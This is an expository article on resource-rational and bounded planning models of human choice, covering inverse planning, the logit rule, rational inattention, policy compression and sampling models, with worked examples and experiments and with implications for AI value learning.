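# Resource-Rational and Bounded Planning Models of Human Decision Makers

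## What a bounded planner is and why inferring values requires one

Resource-rational and bounded planning models describe mathematically how people choose when their time, attention and memory are limited. A bounded planning model explicitly limits the computation a person does before acting, for example by capping the number of steps they look ahead or adding a penalty for using information. A resource-rational model also assumes that the person uses this computation well. Psychologists and economists use such models to explain choices that look like mistakes if one assumes unlimited computation. *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths, 2026) is the most recent book-length account.

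The models are also used to infer what people want from what they do. AI researchers have adopted them for this reason, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces their use in AI alignment to the difficulty of aligning a system with humans whose cognitive abilities are limited. When a person chooses badly, an observer has to decide whether the person wanted the bad outcome or failed to find a better one, and the answer depends on how well the observer thinks the person plans.

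### Reward, policy and planner

The vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choice in steps. It has a set of situations, called states, a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability that an action in one state leads to another state. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used a simple case in which a figure moves through a maze on a 17-by-9 grid towards one of three marked goals. The state consists of the positions of the figure, the walls and the goals. The figure can step in any of eight directions or stay put.

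A reward function assigns a number to how much a person values each outcome or step. In the maze, a straight step has a reward of −1, a diagonal step −√2, and staying put −1, until the figure reaches its goal, after which the reward is 0. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The value of taking action a in situation s, written Q(s, a), is the immediate reward plus the expected reward from everything that follows if the person acts as well as possible from then on. Most models discount later rewards.

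Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a planner as a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all of a person's rationality and biases. A perfect planner returns the policy with the highest expected reward, however much calculation that takes, while a bounded planner can do only a limited amount of calculation.

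Behaviour therefore always depends on both a reward function and a planner. Baker and colleagues open with the example of a woman who is walking down the street, suddenly stops, and runs back the other way. The same movements could come from a planner that pursues its goal erratically, or from a change in her goals because she changed her mind about where to go or finished an errand such as posting a letter.

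### Inverse planning and the logit rule

Inverse planning runs the planner backwards. The observer asks which goals or rewards would have made a planner act as this person did, and weighs the candidates by Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

Here R is a candidate reward function and D is the observed behaviour. The prior, P(R), is how plausible R was before anyone saw the behaviour. The likelihood, P(D | R), is the probability that a person with reward function R would behave this way. The posterior, P(R | D), is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the posteriors of all candidates sum to one.

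Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) applied the rule to whole reward functions. It inferred a probability distribution over them because the evidence seldom singles one out. In a problem with only four situations, for example, at least three reasonable kinds of reward function would explain the same policy. The prior can add information. A prior that favours rewards near zero is appropriate if most situations probably matter little to the person, and one that favours a few high rewards among many low ones is appropriate if there is a goal to reach.

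Changing the model of how a person plans changes the likelihood function and leaves the rest of the calculation the same, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. Names for the method vary. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses "inverse reinforcement learning" only for finding a reward function under which the behaviour is approximately optimal, and "inverse planning" for inverting a planner that may be boundedly rational, whereas Baker and colleagues treat the terms as nearly equivalent. Researchers can also infer the person's limits. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) infers the parameters of a person's resource-bounded planning, whereas most earlier work inferred goals, beliefs or preferences.

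By far the most common likelihood is the logit rule, also known as the Boltzmann rule:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant, beta. Dividing by the sum of these exponentials over all available actions b makes the probabilities add up to one. Beta sets how reliably the person takes the better option. At zero, the person picks at random. With two options whose values differ by one unit, a beta of 1 gives the better option a probability of 73%, a beta of 3 gives it 95%, and the probability approaches 100% as beta grows. When beta is above zero, mistakes that lose more value are less likely. Beta can only be interpreted relative to the unit of reward, because doubling every reward and halving beta leaves the policy unchanged.

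Beta sets how much the observer infers from each action. Ramachandran and Amir describe it as the degree of confidence in the person's ability to choose well. Baker and colleagues note that with a high beta, the model fits very closely when a figure takes the shortest path and very badly when it wanders, while with a low beta it fits most paths moderately and none closely.

The rule is still the default. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to learn from demonstrations. It is also standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that this training usually treats beta as a single fixed measure of how noisy the feedback is, and proposes letting it vary with the context.

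A single noise constant describes a person's limits only crudely, and an invented example shows what can go wrong. A shopper buys soup at the near shop although a shop round the corner sells it for less. The saving is worth 2 units of utility to her, and the detour lowers her utility by 3 units if she dislikes walking or by 1 if she hardly minds it. The near shop is therefore better by 1 unit in the first case and worse by 1 unit in the second. With a beta of 2, the logit rule gives her purchase a probability of 88% if she dislikes walking and 12% if she does not. An observer who began with even odds is 88% sure after one purchase that she dislikes walking, and more than 99.99% sure after five.

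But perhaps she never thinks to look round the corner. A planner that considers only the shop in view predicts the same purchase under both reward functions, so Bayes' rule keeps the odds even whether the observer sees one purchase or five hundred. The observer with the logit model has grown steadily more certain of something the purchases are not evidence for, and an assistant acting on that belief would never mention the cheaper shop. Armstrong and Mindermann, drawing on earlier work by Evans and colleagues, make the same point in general terms. People depart from rationality in systematic ways, and repeated suboptimal actions distort any inference that treats them as random noise.

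The logit rule, as usually applied, adds noise to perfect planning, because the values Q in the formula assume that the person will act optimally at every later step. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) objects that the rule does not respect bounded rationality at all, because a person could follow it perfectly only by estimating every value perfectly. On a more charitable reading, the same formula follows from a penalty on information, and beta is the inverse of the penalty's weight. Even then, the rule describes a limit on attention and not, for example, a short planning horizon.

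How much this matters depends on the size of the mismatch. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated agents in random problems with 10 to 1,000 situations. One kind had learned by trial and error and stopped before reaching the best policy. The other maximised reward over only the next k steps, which makes it a bounded planner in the strict sense. The logit-based method's reward estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell. However, k was only slightly below the full horizon, so the result does not show how well the method would work for people who look two steps ahead in a twenty-step problem.

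### From bounded rationality to resource rationality

The idea that a theory of choice should include the chooser's limits goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he criticized the "economic man" of standard theory, who knows every option, attaches a definite payoff to every outcome and computes the best choice. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He argued that some of the constraints on a choice lie "within the skin of the biological organism", and that a limit on computing capacity belongs in the definition of the problem just as a limit on running speed does. In his formal model, the options a person considers may be only some of those available, as with the soup shopper.

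Simon's main alternative to maximising was to look for an option that is good enough. Someone selling a house sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. A chess player searches until they find a clearly won position. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. Sixteen moves allow about 10^24 continuations, but his method reduced the number to examine to fewer than 100.

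Simon also worked out what an ideal house seller would do. The best acceptance price on any day equals the expected sale price if the house does not sell that day, and calculating it takes virtually complete knowledge of the offers to come. A real seller starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as offers arrive. He rejected finding the best trade-off between sale price and search costs as a general account of choice because the organism "does not in general know these costs".

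Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, two computer scientists, came at the problem from the design of machines. Their 1995 paper (the reference is Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*) credits Simon with useful descriptions but no general prescriptive framework. Perfect rationality, they point out, is a standard no real agent can meet, since choosing takes computation and computation takes time. Asking the agent to pick the best computation for each decision only moves the difficulty, because picking it takes computation too. Their solution was to optimise over programs:

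l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

V is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in the set of environments E, taking into account the time the program takes. Some program that the machine can run always attains the maximum V, so bounded optimality is achievable by definition. In simple settings, the optimal program is easy to identify. Suppose three procedures have quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a deadline at six seconds, the second is optimal. If instead each second reduces utility by a fixed amount, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the loss from its running time.

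Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, transferred this standard from machines to minds. For a single decision, the resource-rational strategy is

h* = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, κ)] }, over all strategies h in H_B

H_B is the set of strategies that brain B can carry out with the memory and operations it has. Lieder and Griffiths call these strategies "heuristics". u(result) is the utility of the judgment or decision the strategy leads to. The cost depends on t, how long the strategy runs, on ρ, the cognitive resources it uses or blocks meanwhile, and on κ, the opportunity cost of those resources per unit of time. (Lieder and Griffiths write λ for κ; I use κ to avoid confusion with the cost of information.) Both the utility and the cost are expectations over the situations the person might be in, given the environment and what the person has observed and believes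 at the start.

Suppose someone needs a phone contract. Taking the first one on the list is worth 5 units and takes a minute, comparing prices is worth 8 and takes four minutes, and checking every contract against last year's bills is worth 9 and takes ten. If each minute spent subtracts 0.1 units, the full check is best, with a net value of 8. At 0.5 units a minute, comparing prices is best, with 6. At 2 units a minute, taking the first contract is best, with 3. The person wants the same things from a phone contract in all three cases, but an observer who ignored the value of their time would infer three different sets of preferences.

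Lieder and Griffiths answer Simon's objection by arguing that people need not solve this optimisation in their heads, because evolution, development and learning have mostly solved it for them and left them with simple rules. They add a version in which the strategy need only be best given the limited information a person has acquired about the environment. I see no reason to think this removes the difficulty for the modeller, who still has to choose a value for κ and decide which strategies belong in H_B.

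### Limits, good use of limits, and inference

The evidence that people use their limited cognitive resources well is mixed. Much of the support comes from work that explains known biases as sensible ways to limit mental effort. But Lieder and Griffiths report that people making simple perceptual judgments gather more information before deciding than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires. In *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, Lieder compared people choosing among several gambles with the best strategies a computer could find for the task, and estimated that their decisions were at most 88% as resource-rational as they could be. Other experiments in the same work found that people improve with practice, thinking more where they had thought too little and less where they had thought too much. Lieder and Griffiths hold that it is "too early to know how resource-rational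 people really are", and offer the principle as a method for building models.

Whether people use their limited computation well is a separate question from whether assuming so helps to infer their values. A bounded planner can improve the inference even if people use their computation badly. A model of the soup shopper, for example, only needs to predict that she ignores the shop round the corner, whether or not that is wise. Even if people were perfectly resource-rational, assuming so might help little, because someone may make the same choice whether thinking is hard for them or their preference is weak. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot determine both the planner and the reward. They also doubt that resource rationality will supply the missing assumptions, because working out which biases are computationally optimal seems extremely difficult in practice, and because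 the exercise depends on the assumption that human goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they reject.

To recover a person's values with such a model, the modeller first chooses a kind of limit, such as a penalty on information, a few mental samples, a short horizon or a simplified picture of the problem. The modeller then identifies the strategy this person uses, if possible from records of the deliberation as well as the final choice, because a wrong strategy corrupts every later step. It makes sense to invert the model and infer rewards only after this. The modeller must then separate the effort of thinking from the rewards, so that a hurried choice is not mistaken for a preference. Finally, the modeller tests the recovered rewards against what the person is known to value and checks whether they do better than those inferred with the plain logit rule.

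## Deriving choice noise from the cost of information

The logit rule describes how often people make mistakes but does not explain why they make them. Economists usually derive it by assuming that people judge each option's value with a random error, and that the errors follow the extreme value distribution, a lopsided bell curve. They have no clear economic or psychological reason for choosing that curve. Rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims introduced in papers of 1998 and 2003, leads to nearly the same rule by way of people's limits. A rationally inattentive person chooses what to learn before acting, and pays for it in proportion to the uncertainty it removes. She makes mistakes because avoiding them all would take more information than it is worth. (Costly information is only one possible source of variable choice, since someone who judges options by imagining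 a few outcomes will also vary from one occasion to the next.)

### What information costs

Rational inattention measures uncertainty by entropy, a quantity from information theory. If someone gives the possible states of the world the probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, the entropy of her belief is

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Entropy is zero when she is certain and highest when every state seems equally likely. With M equally likely states it is log M, so a fair coin has an entropy of log 2, which is one bit in base 2 and about 0.69 with the natural logarithm. All the numbers below use the natural logarithm. If she becomes 73% sure that the coin landed heads, the entropy falls to 0.58.

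Mutual information is the amount by which a signal reduces entropy on average. A hint that always leaves her 73% sure which way the coin landed has a mutual information of 0.69 − 0.58 = 0.11. Rational inattention multiplies this by a price:

cost = λ × (H(belief before) − E[H(belief after)])

Lambda is the cost of information, in units of reward. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, motivate the formula by imagining someone who learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed cost each. The expected number of questions is proportional to the mutual information. She can ask any question, so she can learn one thing in detail and ignore everything else.

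### From costly attention to the logit rule

Matějka and McKay worked out how such a person chooses among N actions. The state of the world is a list of payoffs, v_1 to v_N, one for each action. She starts with a prior belief about the state and first chooses which signals she might receive and how likely each one is in each state. She then receives a signal, updates her belief by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. She chooses the signals and their probabilities to maximise the expected payoff of her action minus the cost of the information.

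She could choose any set of signals, but she never needs more than one per action. Suppose two different signals would both lead her to take the train. She could merge them into one that tells her only that one of the two has occurred. The train was the best choice after each of them, so it is still the best choice after the merged signal, and her expected payoff stays the same. The merged signal carries less information, so it costs less. The best signals therefore amount to recommendations, such as "take the train", and the cost of information depends only on the mutual information between the state and the action.

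This leaves her to choose P_i(v), the probability of taking action i in state v. Let P⁰_i be her average probability of taking action i, over all the states she thinks possible. If she takes action i slightly more often in state v, she gains its payoff v_i, but she also pays more for information if her behaviour in this state already departs from her average. At the optimum, the payoff minus this extra cost is the same number, μ(v), for every action she ever takes:

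v_i − λ log(P_i(v) / P⁰_i) = μ(v)

Solving for P_i(v) and making the probabilities add up to one gives the choice rule:

P_i(v) = P⁰_i exp(v_i / λ) / Σ_j P⁰_j exp(v_j / λ)

In a given state, the probability of choosing action i is proportional to P⁰_i exp(v_i / λ), where P⁰_i is the action's average choice probability and v_i is its payoff. The average probabilities are part of the solution, not free parameters. They maximise the expectation of λ log Σ_i P⁰_i exp(v_i / λ) under the decision maker's prior, so they depend on that prior and on λ but not on the actual state.

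If all the actions look alike to the decision maker before she investigates, every average probability P⁰_i equals 1/N. These probabilities then cancel, leaving the ordinary logit rule with beta equal to 1/λ.

A numerical case shows the trade-off. A traveller chooses between a train, which has a payoff of 0.5 for certain, and a bus, which has a payoff of 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow. Fast and slow are equally likely, and lambda is 0.5. By symmetry she takes the bus half the time on average, so P⁰ is 0.5 for both options and cancels. When the bus is fast, she takes it with probability

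e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73

and when it is slow, with probability

e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹) = 1 / (1 + 2.72) = 0.27

Under her best strategy, she chooses the wrong vehicle 27% of the time. Her average payoff is 0.62, and subtracting the information cost of 0.06 leaves 0.56. She would get 0.5 if she learned nothing. If she found out for certain, her payoff would be 0.75 but her information cost would be 0.35, leaving only 0.40.

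### Where the rule departs from plain logit

The traveller's choices so far match the plain logit rule exactly, but they stop matching it when her expectations change. If she moves to a city where 60% of buses are fast, her average probability of taking the bus is 0.72. She takes it 87% of the time when it is fast and 48% of the time when it is slow. The payoffs on fast and slow days have not changed, so the plain logit rule would still predict 73% and 27%. If 75% of buses are fast, she stops checking and always takes the bus, even when it is slow. Matějka and McKay prove that expecting more from an action never makes someone less likely to take it, and makes her more likely to take it in every state unless she already takes it always or never.

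The two rules also treat near-identical options differently. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out that the plain logit rule fails when someone who is indifferent between a bus and a train is offered a second bus that differs only in colour. The rule gives each vehicle a probability of one third, so adding the second bus raises the share of bus trips from a half to two thirds. A rationally inattentive traveller knows that the buses are equally good, so she treats them as one option and still takes the train half the time. If the buses differ in speed, her choice also depends on how their speeds are related. When one bus tends to be fast on days when the other is slow, she may use all her attention to find out which is faster and never take the train, even though both buses are occasionally slow on the same day.

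Adding an option can even make an existing one more popular. Suppose an investor can take a safe payment of 0.5 or buy a share that pays 1 in a boom and nothing otherwise. A boom is so unlikely that she does not bother to study the economy and always takes the safe payment. Then someone offers her a third option with a large gain in normal times and an equally large loss in a boom. She now has good reason to find out whether a boom is coming, and when she learns that one is, she buys the share she had always ignored. This cannot happen in any random utility model, including plain logit, because these models assume that a person picks the best option according to randomly fluctuating tastes, so a new option can only take choices away from the others.

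### How a value learner can misread these choices

The rule can also be written as an ordinary logit rule with λ log P⁰_i added to each action's payoff. This term comes from expectations, but an observer who assumes plain logit will attribute it to the person's tastes. Suppose an observer records the traveller's choices in the city where 60% of buses are fast, knows how fast the bus was each day, and has the correct beta of 2. To this observer, she will seem to value a bus ride 0.46 units more than its speed warrants, which is nearly the value of the train. An assistant that had learned this apparent preference would keep booking her on buses after she moved to a city where most of them are slow.

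As with the soup shopper, more data of the same kind would not correct the mistake. Choices made under one set of expectations show only the sum of the payoff and the bonus, and many combinations give the same sum. Choices made after expectations change can separate the two, because she would keep a real fondness for buses in the new city but not the bonus.

Beta can also vary with the situation. In Matějka and McKay's formula, lambda is constant because the cost is proportional to mutual information. With a different cost, lambda becomes the marginal cost of information at the point where the person stops learning. In Sims's 2003 version, information is free up to a fixed capacity and unavailable beyond it. If all the payoffs double, someone with a proportional cost learns more and makes fewer mistakes, while someone with a fixed capacity makes exactly as many as before. An observer who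 kept beta constant would wrongly infer that the second person's stakes had not changed. The observer therefore has to estimate lambda for each situation, together with the reward.

### Testing the entropy cost

Experiments on rational inattention test whether people adjust their attention to what they stand to gain, and whether they adjust it by as much as the entropy cost implies. In *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* (Caplin and Dean, 2013), participants looked at a screen of 100 red and blue balls and judged which of two equally likely mixtures it showed. In an easier version, 41 people had to tell 47 red balls from 53, and in a harder one, 46 people had to tell 49 from 51. The prize for a right answer was $2, $10, $20 or $30, and each person answered 50 questions at each prize.

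For two equally likely states and a prize of x, the entropy cost implies that the probability of a right answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−x/λ)). Accuracy at one prize therefore determines λ, which determines accuracy at every other prize. People became more accurate as the prize rose, but by less than the formula predicts, so the estimated λ was higher for larger prizes. Risk aversion could explain some of this, since $30 may be worth less than fifteen times as much as $2 to a participant. Caplin and Dean measured each person's attitude to risk and repeated the analysis for the 50 people whose data allowed it. λ still rose significantly for 13 of them and fell for only 2.

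Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, ran four further experiments with the same kind of display. They set no time limit, so anyone could have counted the balls, and mistakes reflect how much effort people were willing to make. In the experiments on new options and on incentives, they rewarded people with percentage points added to their chance of winning a cash prize, because risk aversion over money does not distort such rewards.

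Dean and Neligh tested whether adding a new option can make an existing one more popular. Their 28 participants chose between a safe 50 points and an option that paid a little more than 50 in one state and less in the other. The experimenters then added a third option that paid 100 points in one state and nothing in the other. In the state where the original risky option was the best choice, people took it 28% of the time before the addition and 56% afterwards. This increase rules out random utility models and models in which people receive a noisy signal whose quality they cannot change.

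The incentive experiment offered 52 people 5, 40, 70 or 95 points for a right answer. Average accuracy rose from 67% at 5 points to 75% at 95. Under the entropy cost, someone who is right 67% of the time for 5 points has a lambda of about 7, and should be right more than 99.99% of the time for 95. Averaging over people with different lambdas can make the response look too flat, but the same pattern appeared within individuals. Dean and Neligh compared each person's accuracy across pairs of prizes, and found that it rose significantly more slowly than the entropy cost predicts in 66 of 221 pairs and significantly faster in 8. Even so, 81% of the participants showed no significant departure from rational inattention with some cost function, so they seemed to trade off accuracy against effort, though not in the way the entropy cost predicts.

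An error of this size matters a great deal for a value learner. If the learner estimated a lambda of 7 from the 5-point questions and applied it to the 95-point questions, it would infer from an accuracy of 75% that a right answer was worth about 8 points to the participants.

Another experiment, with 54 people, varied the prior probability of one state from 50% to 85% while the prize stayed at $10. Under the entropy cost, the belief on which someone acts does not depend on the prior, as long as she still investigates. The traveller, for example, is 73% sure that the bus is fast whenever she takes it, whether 50% or 60% of buses are fast. Once the prior exceeds 73%, she stops investigating. The results partly matched these predictions. Around 30% of the people whose earlier answers implied that they should stop investigating always picked the likelier answer, compared with at most 13% of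 those who should have continued. The beliefs of those who should have continued mostly stayed about the same when the prior changed.

In the last experiment, 23 people judged whether a display had more than 50 red balls. In the widest version, the true number could be anything from 41 to 60. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from 50. Under the entropy cost, people should be equally accurate with 51 red balls and with 60, because the payoffs are the same. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the states, so it can't reflect that 50 and 51 look more alike than 50 and 60.

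Dean and Neligh compared several alternative costs. The simplest raises mutual information to a power, so that each extra unit costs more than the last. In the incentive experiment the best-fitting power was 4.2, so learning twice as much costs nearly nineteen times as much. Another replaces entropy with generalised entropy, a family of uncertainty measures that has one extra parameter and includes ordinary entropy as a special case. Caplin and Dean had already found that a cost of this type cut the average squared error in predicting people's beliefs from 0.020 to 0.002. A third, from the economists Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford, adds a cost for telling neighbouring states apart. The table compares their fit using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models.

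| Cost function | Incentive experiment | Experiment with up to 20 states | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 372 | 479 | 1,681 |
| Entropy, plus neighbouring states | 372 | 313 | 1,675 |
| Power of mutual information, plus neighbouring states | 41 | 315 | 647 |
| Generalised entropy, plus neighbouring states | 42 | 315 | 624 |

The cost for neighbouring states makes no difference in the incentive experiment, which had only two states. In the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Dean and Neligh (2023) again concluded that people adjust their attention to incentives and that a cost linear in entropy does not fit the data. All of this evidence comes from students judging coloured balls, so the fitted powers and parameters may not apply to decisions such as choosing a pension.

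Different cost functions produce different choice rules, and logit is only one of them. Fosgerau, Melo, de Palma and Shum showed in 2020 that, for given expectations, every random utility model that adds a random error to each payoff has the same choice probabilities as a rational inattention model with some generalised entropy cost, and vice versa. An observer who sees choices under only one set of expectations therefore cannot tell fluctuating tastes from costly attention. Dean and Neligh could tell them apart because they changed the options.

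### Policy compression and the pull of habit

Psychologists reached the same formula from the limits of memory. In rational inattention the person does not know the payoffs. In policy compression, she may have learned them perfectly well but has a limited ability to adapt what she does to each situation. The amount by which her actions depend on the situation is her policy complexity, which is the mutual information between states and actions. It is zero if she does the same thing everywhere. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, give the best policy for someone whose complexity cannot exceed a fixed capacity:

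π(a | s) ∝ P(a) exp(β Q(s, a))

P(a) is how often she takes action a across all situations. The formula is Matějka and McKay's, with Q in place of the payoff and beta in place of 1/λ. Beta rises with her capacity, so if her capacity is small, P(a) dominates and she mostly repeats what she usually does. On this account, habit is a policy that requires little information and works well enough.

Lai and Gershman tested this on 200 people recruited online, who learned which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. In one task, one key was right for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second, equally good key. A standard learner would use the two good keys equally often, but people preferred the key that worked for every picture, by about 0.3 standard deviations. They also earned more than in a control condition where each picture had its own key, although their policies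 were simpler. In another task, one picture appeared three times as often as each of the others. When people made mistakes on the rarer pictures, they tended to press the key that was right for the common one, though this effect was smaller.

An observer who used the plain logit rule would wrongly conclude from these preferences that people valued one key more, although both keys earned the same reward by design.

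The same pull appears in physical movement. In *Use-dependent Biases as Optimal Action under Information Bottleneck*, Deng and Haith (2024) asked 28 people to reach for targets spread along an arc, with the central target appearing in 70% of trials. If the cost of a reach grows with the square of its error, the formula implies that people will aim at a weighted average of the true target and their usual one, with more weight on the usual one when capacity is low. The reaches were biased towards the central target. For the outermost targets, 60 degrees away, the estimated pull was about 4 degrees with the non-dominant hand and about 2 with the dominant hand, which people control more precisely.

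Policy compression also predicts response time, which plain logit does not. Lai and Gershman assume that a person stores the situation in memory as a code and reads it bit by bit to find the action. A more complex policy needs more bits, so response time should increase in proportion to complexity. When they cut the time allowed for a response from two seconds to one, policy complexity fell by about half a standard deviation, and people pressed the most common key more often.

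*Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making* (Liu, Gershman and Bari; online 2025, journal issue 2026) examined how mental cost grows with policy complexity in four experiments, each with 97 to 153 participants after exclusions. People used more complex policies when the wait between trials was longer, when there were more pictures to remember, and when rewards were larger. Average response time rose roughly linearly with complexity. Participants' policies were also simpler than those that would have earned the most per second, which suggests that complexity has a mental cost beyond the time it takes. In all four experiments, a quadratic cost fitted better than a cost proportional to complexity, and far better than no cost. Liu and colleagues preregistered their behavioural tests but fitted the cost models afterwards. Still, their result agrees with Dean and Neligh's power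 cost in a quite different task. In both, each additional unit of information costs more than the last, so beta falls as people use more information.

One of the four experiments shows that misjudging people's rewards can distort estimates of their information costs. In its low-reward condition, a right answer paid at most 0.025 cents and a wrong one paid 0.024. Someone who cared only about the money should have made no effort, but the participants still adapted their responses to the pictures, apparently because they liked being right. To fit the data, Liu and colleagues had to assume that a right answer was worth 75% as much to participants as in the high-reward condition, where it usually paid 2.5 cents. An observer who counted only the payments as rewards would have to conclude that the cost of information was almost zero.

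All of these experiments involve single choices, whereas planning involves a series of them. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, extend policy compression to sequences (this Sims is a cognitive scientist and not the economist). Their learning algorithm subtracts an information cost from the reward at every step:

reward − price × (log π(a | s) − log P(a))

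The information cost is high when the agent takes an action that it seldom takes in other situations. The agent learns the value of an action from its own later behaviour, so the value, unlike Q in the plain logit rule, reflects later mistakes and information costs. Wu and Sims tested the algorithm on simulated agents in two small grid worlds, a frozen lake with holes and a path along a cliff. A higher weight on the information cost led to simpler policies and lower rewards, but the agents still behaved precisely where a mistake would be serious, such as on the narrow path above the cliff. After the layout changed, agents with a high weight lost less at first but did worse in the end. Wu and Sims also predict longer reaction times in the dangerous places, but they calculate these from the information cost and have not compared them with human data.

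## Modelling deliberation as drawing a few samples

The rationally inattentive traveller makes mistakes because finding out more about the world takes too much effort. People also make mistakes about things they already know, because working out what might happen takes time, so they consider only a few possibilities. Sampling models describe this kind of thinking. Someone choosing between a bridge and a tunnel on the way to the airport imagines today's traffic two or three times and takes the route that does better in what she imagined. Tomorrow, with the same beliefs, she may imagine different traffic and take the other route.

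She first draws k possible states of the world, S_1 to S_k, from her beliefs, so that a state she thinks twice as likely comes to mind twice as often. She then takes the action with the highest total payoff over those states:

a* = argmax [U(a, S_1) + … + U(a, S_k)], over all actions a

U(a, S) is the payoff of action a in state S. A perfect reasoner would weight the payoff in every possible state by that state's probability. Averaging the payoffs over k sampled states gives nearly the same answer when k is very large.

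Suppose the bridge is faster with probability 0.7 and she only cares about picking the faster route, so she follows the majority of her samples. With three samples, she takes the bridge if at least two favour it, which happens with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. If q is her probability of taking the bridge, she is right with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q).

| Samples | Takes the bridge | Picks the faster route |
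|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% |
| 5 | 84% | 63% |
| Perfect reasoner | 100% | 70% |

The first sample improves her accuracy by 8 percentage points, and the next two together add only 3.

### When one sample is enough

The time she spends imagining traffic postpones her next decision. Suppose she faces a long series of such choices. Each takes 10 seconds to carry out, plus one second per sample, and pays $1 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. She earns $3.00 a minute by guessing, $3.16 with one sample, $2.83 with three and $2.54 with five. At these payoffs, one sample is best whenever carrying out a choice takes between about 6 and 34 times as long as drawing a sample. If a wrong choice loses $1, accuracy matters more, and she earns $1.08 a minute with five samples, compared with $0.87 with one.

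Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, solved the general problem. They assume that each sample is an independent draw from the person's beliefs, that sampling uses only time, and that the person wants the highest reward per unit of time. She does not know in advance how strongly her beliefs will favour one option, so they average over all probabilities from 0.5 to 1 that the more likely option is correct. Her average accuracy is then 67% with one sample, 70% with three and 71% with five, against 75% for a perfect reasoner. If mistakes carry no penalty, one sample is best when acting takes between 3 and 39 times as long as drawing a sample. (Vul and colleagues give a lower limit of 2, but their formula gives 3.) If a mistake loses as much as a right answer earns, one sample is best when acting takes up to about 9 times as long.

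The conclusion holds under some changes to the set-up. A person who keeps sampling until one option leads by a fixed margin uses her samples more efficiently, but still draws very few on average. With up to 32 options, one sample is still best for a wide range of times per sample, although the best number rises to as many as 75 when each sample takes very little time.

Nobody has measured how long a sample takes. Vul and colleagues speculate that acting takes about ten times as long as drawing a sample in a typical experiment, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering one hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds. At that ratio, one sample is clearly best if mistakes carry no penalty, but three samples do slightly better than one if the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a success.

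The assumption of only two payoffs matters more. In Russian roulette, a player who imagines one outcome overlooks the bullet 83% of the time, and one who imagines five still overlooks it 40% of the time. Vul and colleagues suggest that people might compensate by imagining high-stakes states more often than their probability warrants. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* develops this idea into a full model. The evidence for the idea is mixed. Li, Falbén and colleagues (2024) found that probability, but not utility, influenced the outcomes people imagined (*Probability, but not utility, influences repeated mental simulations of risky events*).

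### Evidence from individual choices

The best-known evidence for sampling is probability matching. In the standard experiment, people repeatedly predict which of two lights will come on. If one light comes on 70% of the time, the best strategy is always to predict that light, but many people predict it on roughly 70% of trials. This lowers their accuracy by 12 percentage points. Someone who drew one sample per trial would behave the same way.

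A second kind of evidence comes from comparing individuals with crowds. In an experiment by Griffiths and Tenenbaum, people estimated the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best possible estimate, but individual answers were about as spread out as real baking times. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei showed in 2008 that a model in which each person has only two samples fits such data, and concluded that people were doing something qualitatively different from Bayesian inference. Vul and colleagues reply that someone who draws samples from the correct beliefs and whose time is valuable should behave this way.

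If people choose the number of samples, k, sensibly, they should draw more when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this on 25 earlier studies of probability matching. For each study, they calculated how many more cents a participant would earn by always picking the better option than by matching, and estimated the number of samples from how often participants picked the better option. The extra earnings and the estimated number of samples had a correlation of 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.81. The studies also differed in many other ways, so the stakes may not be the cause.

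### From samples to probability judgments

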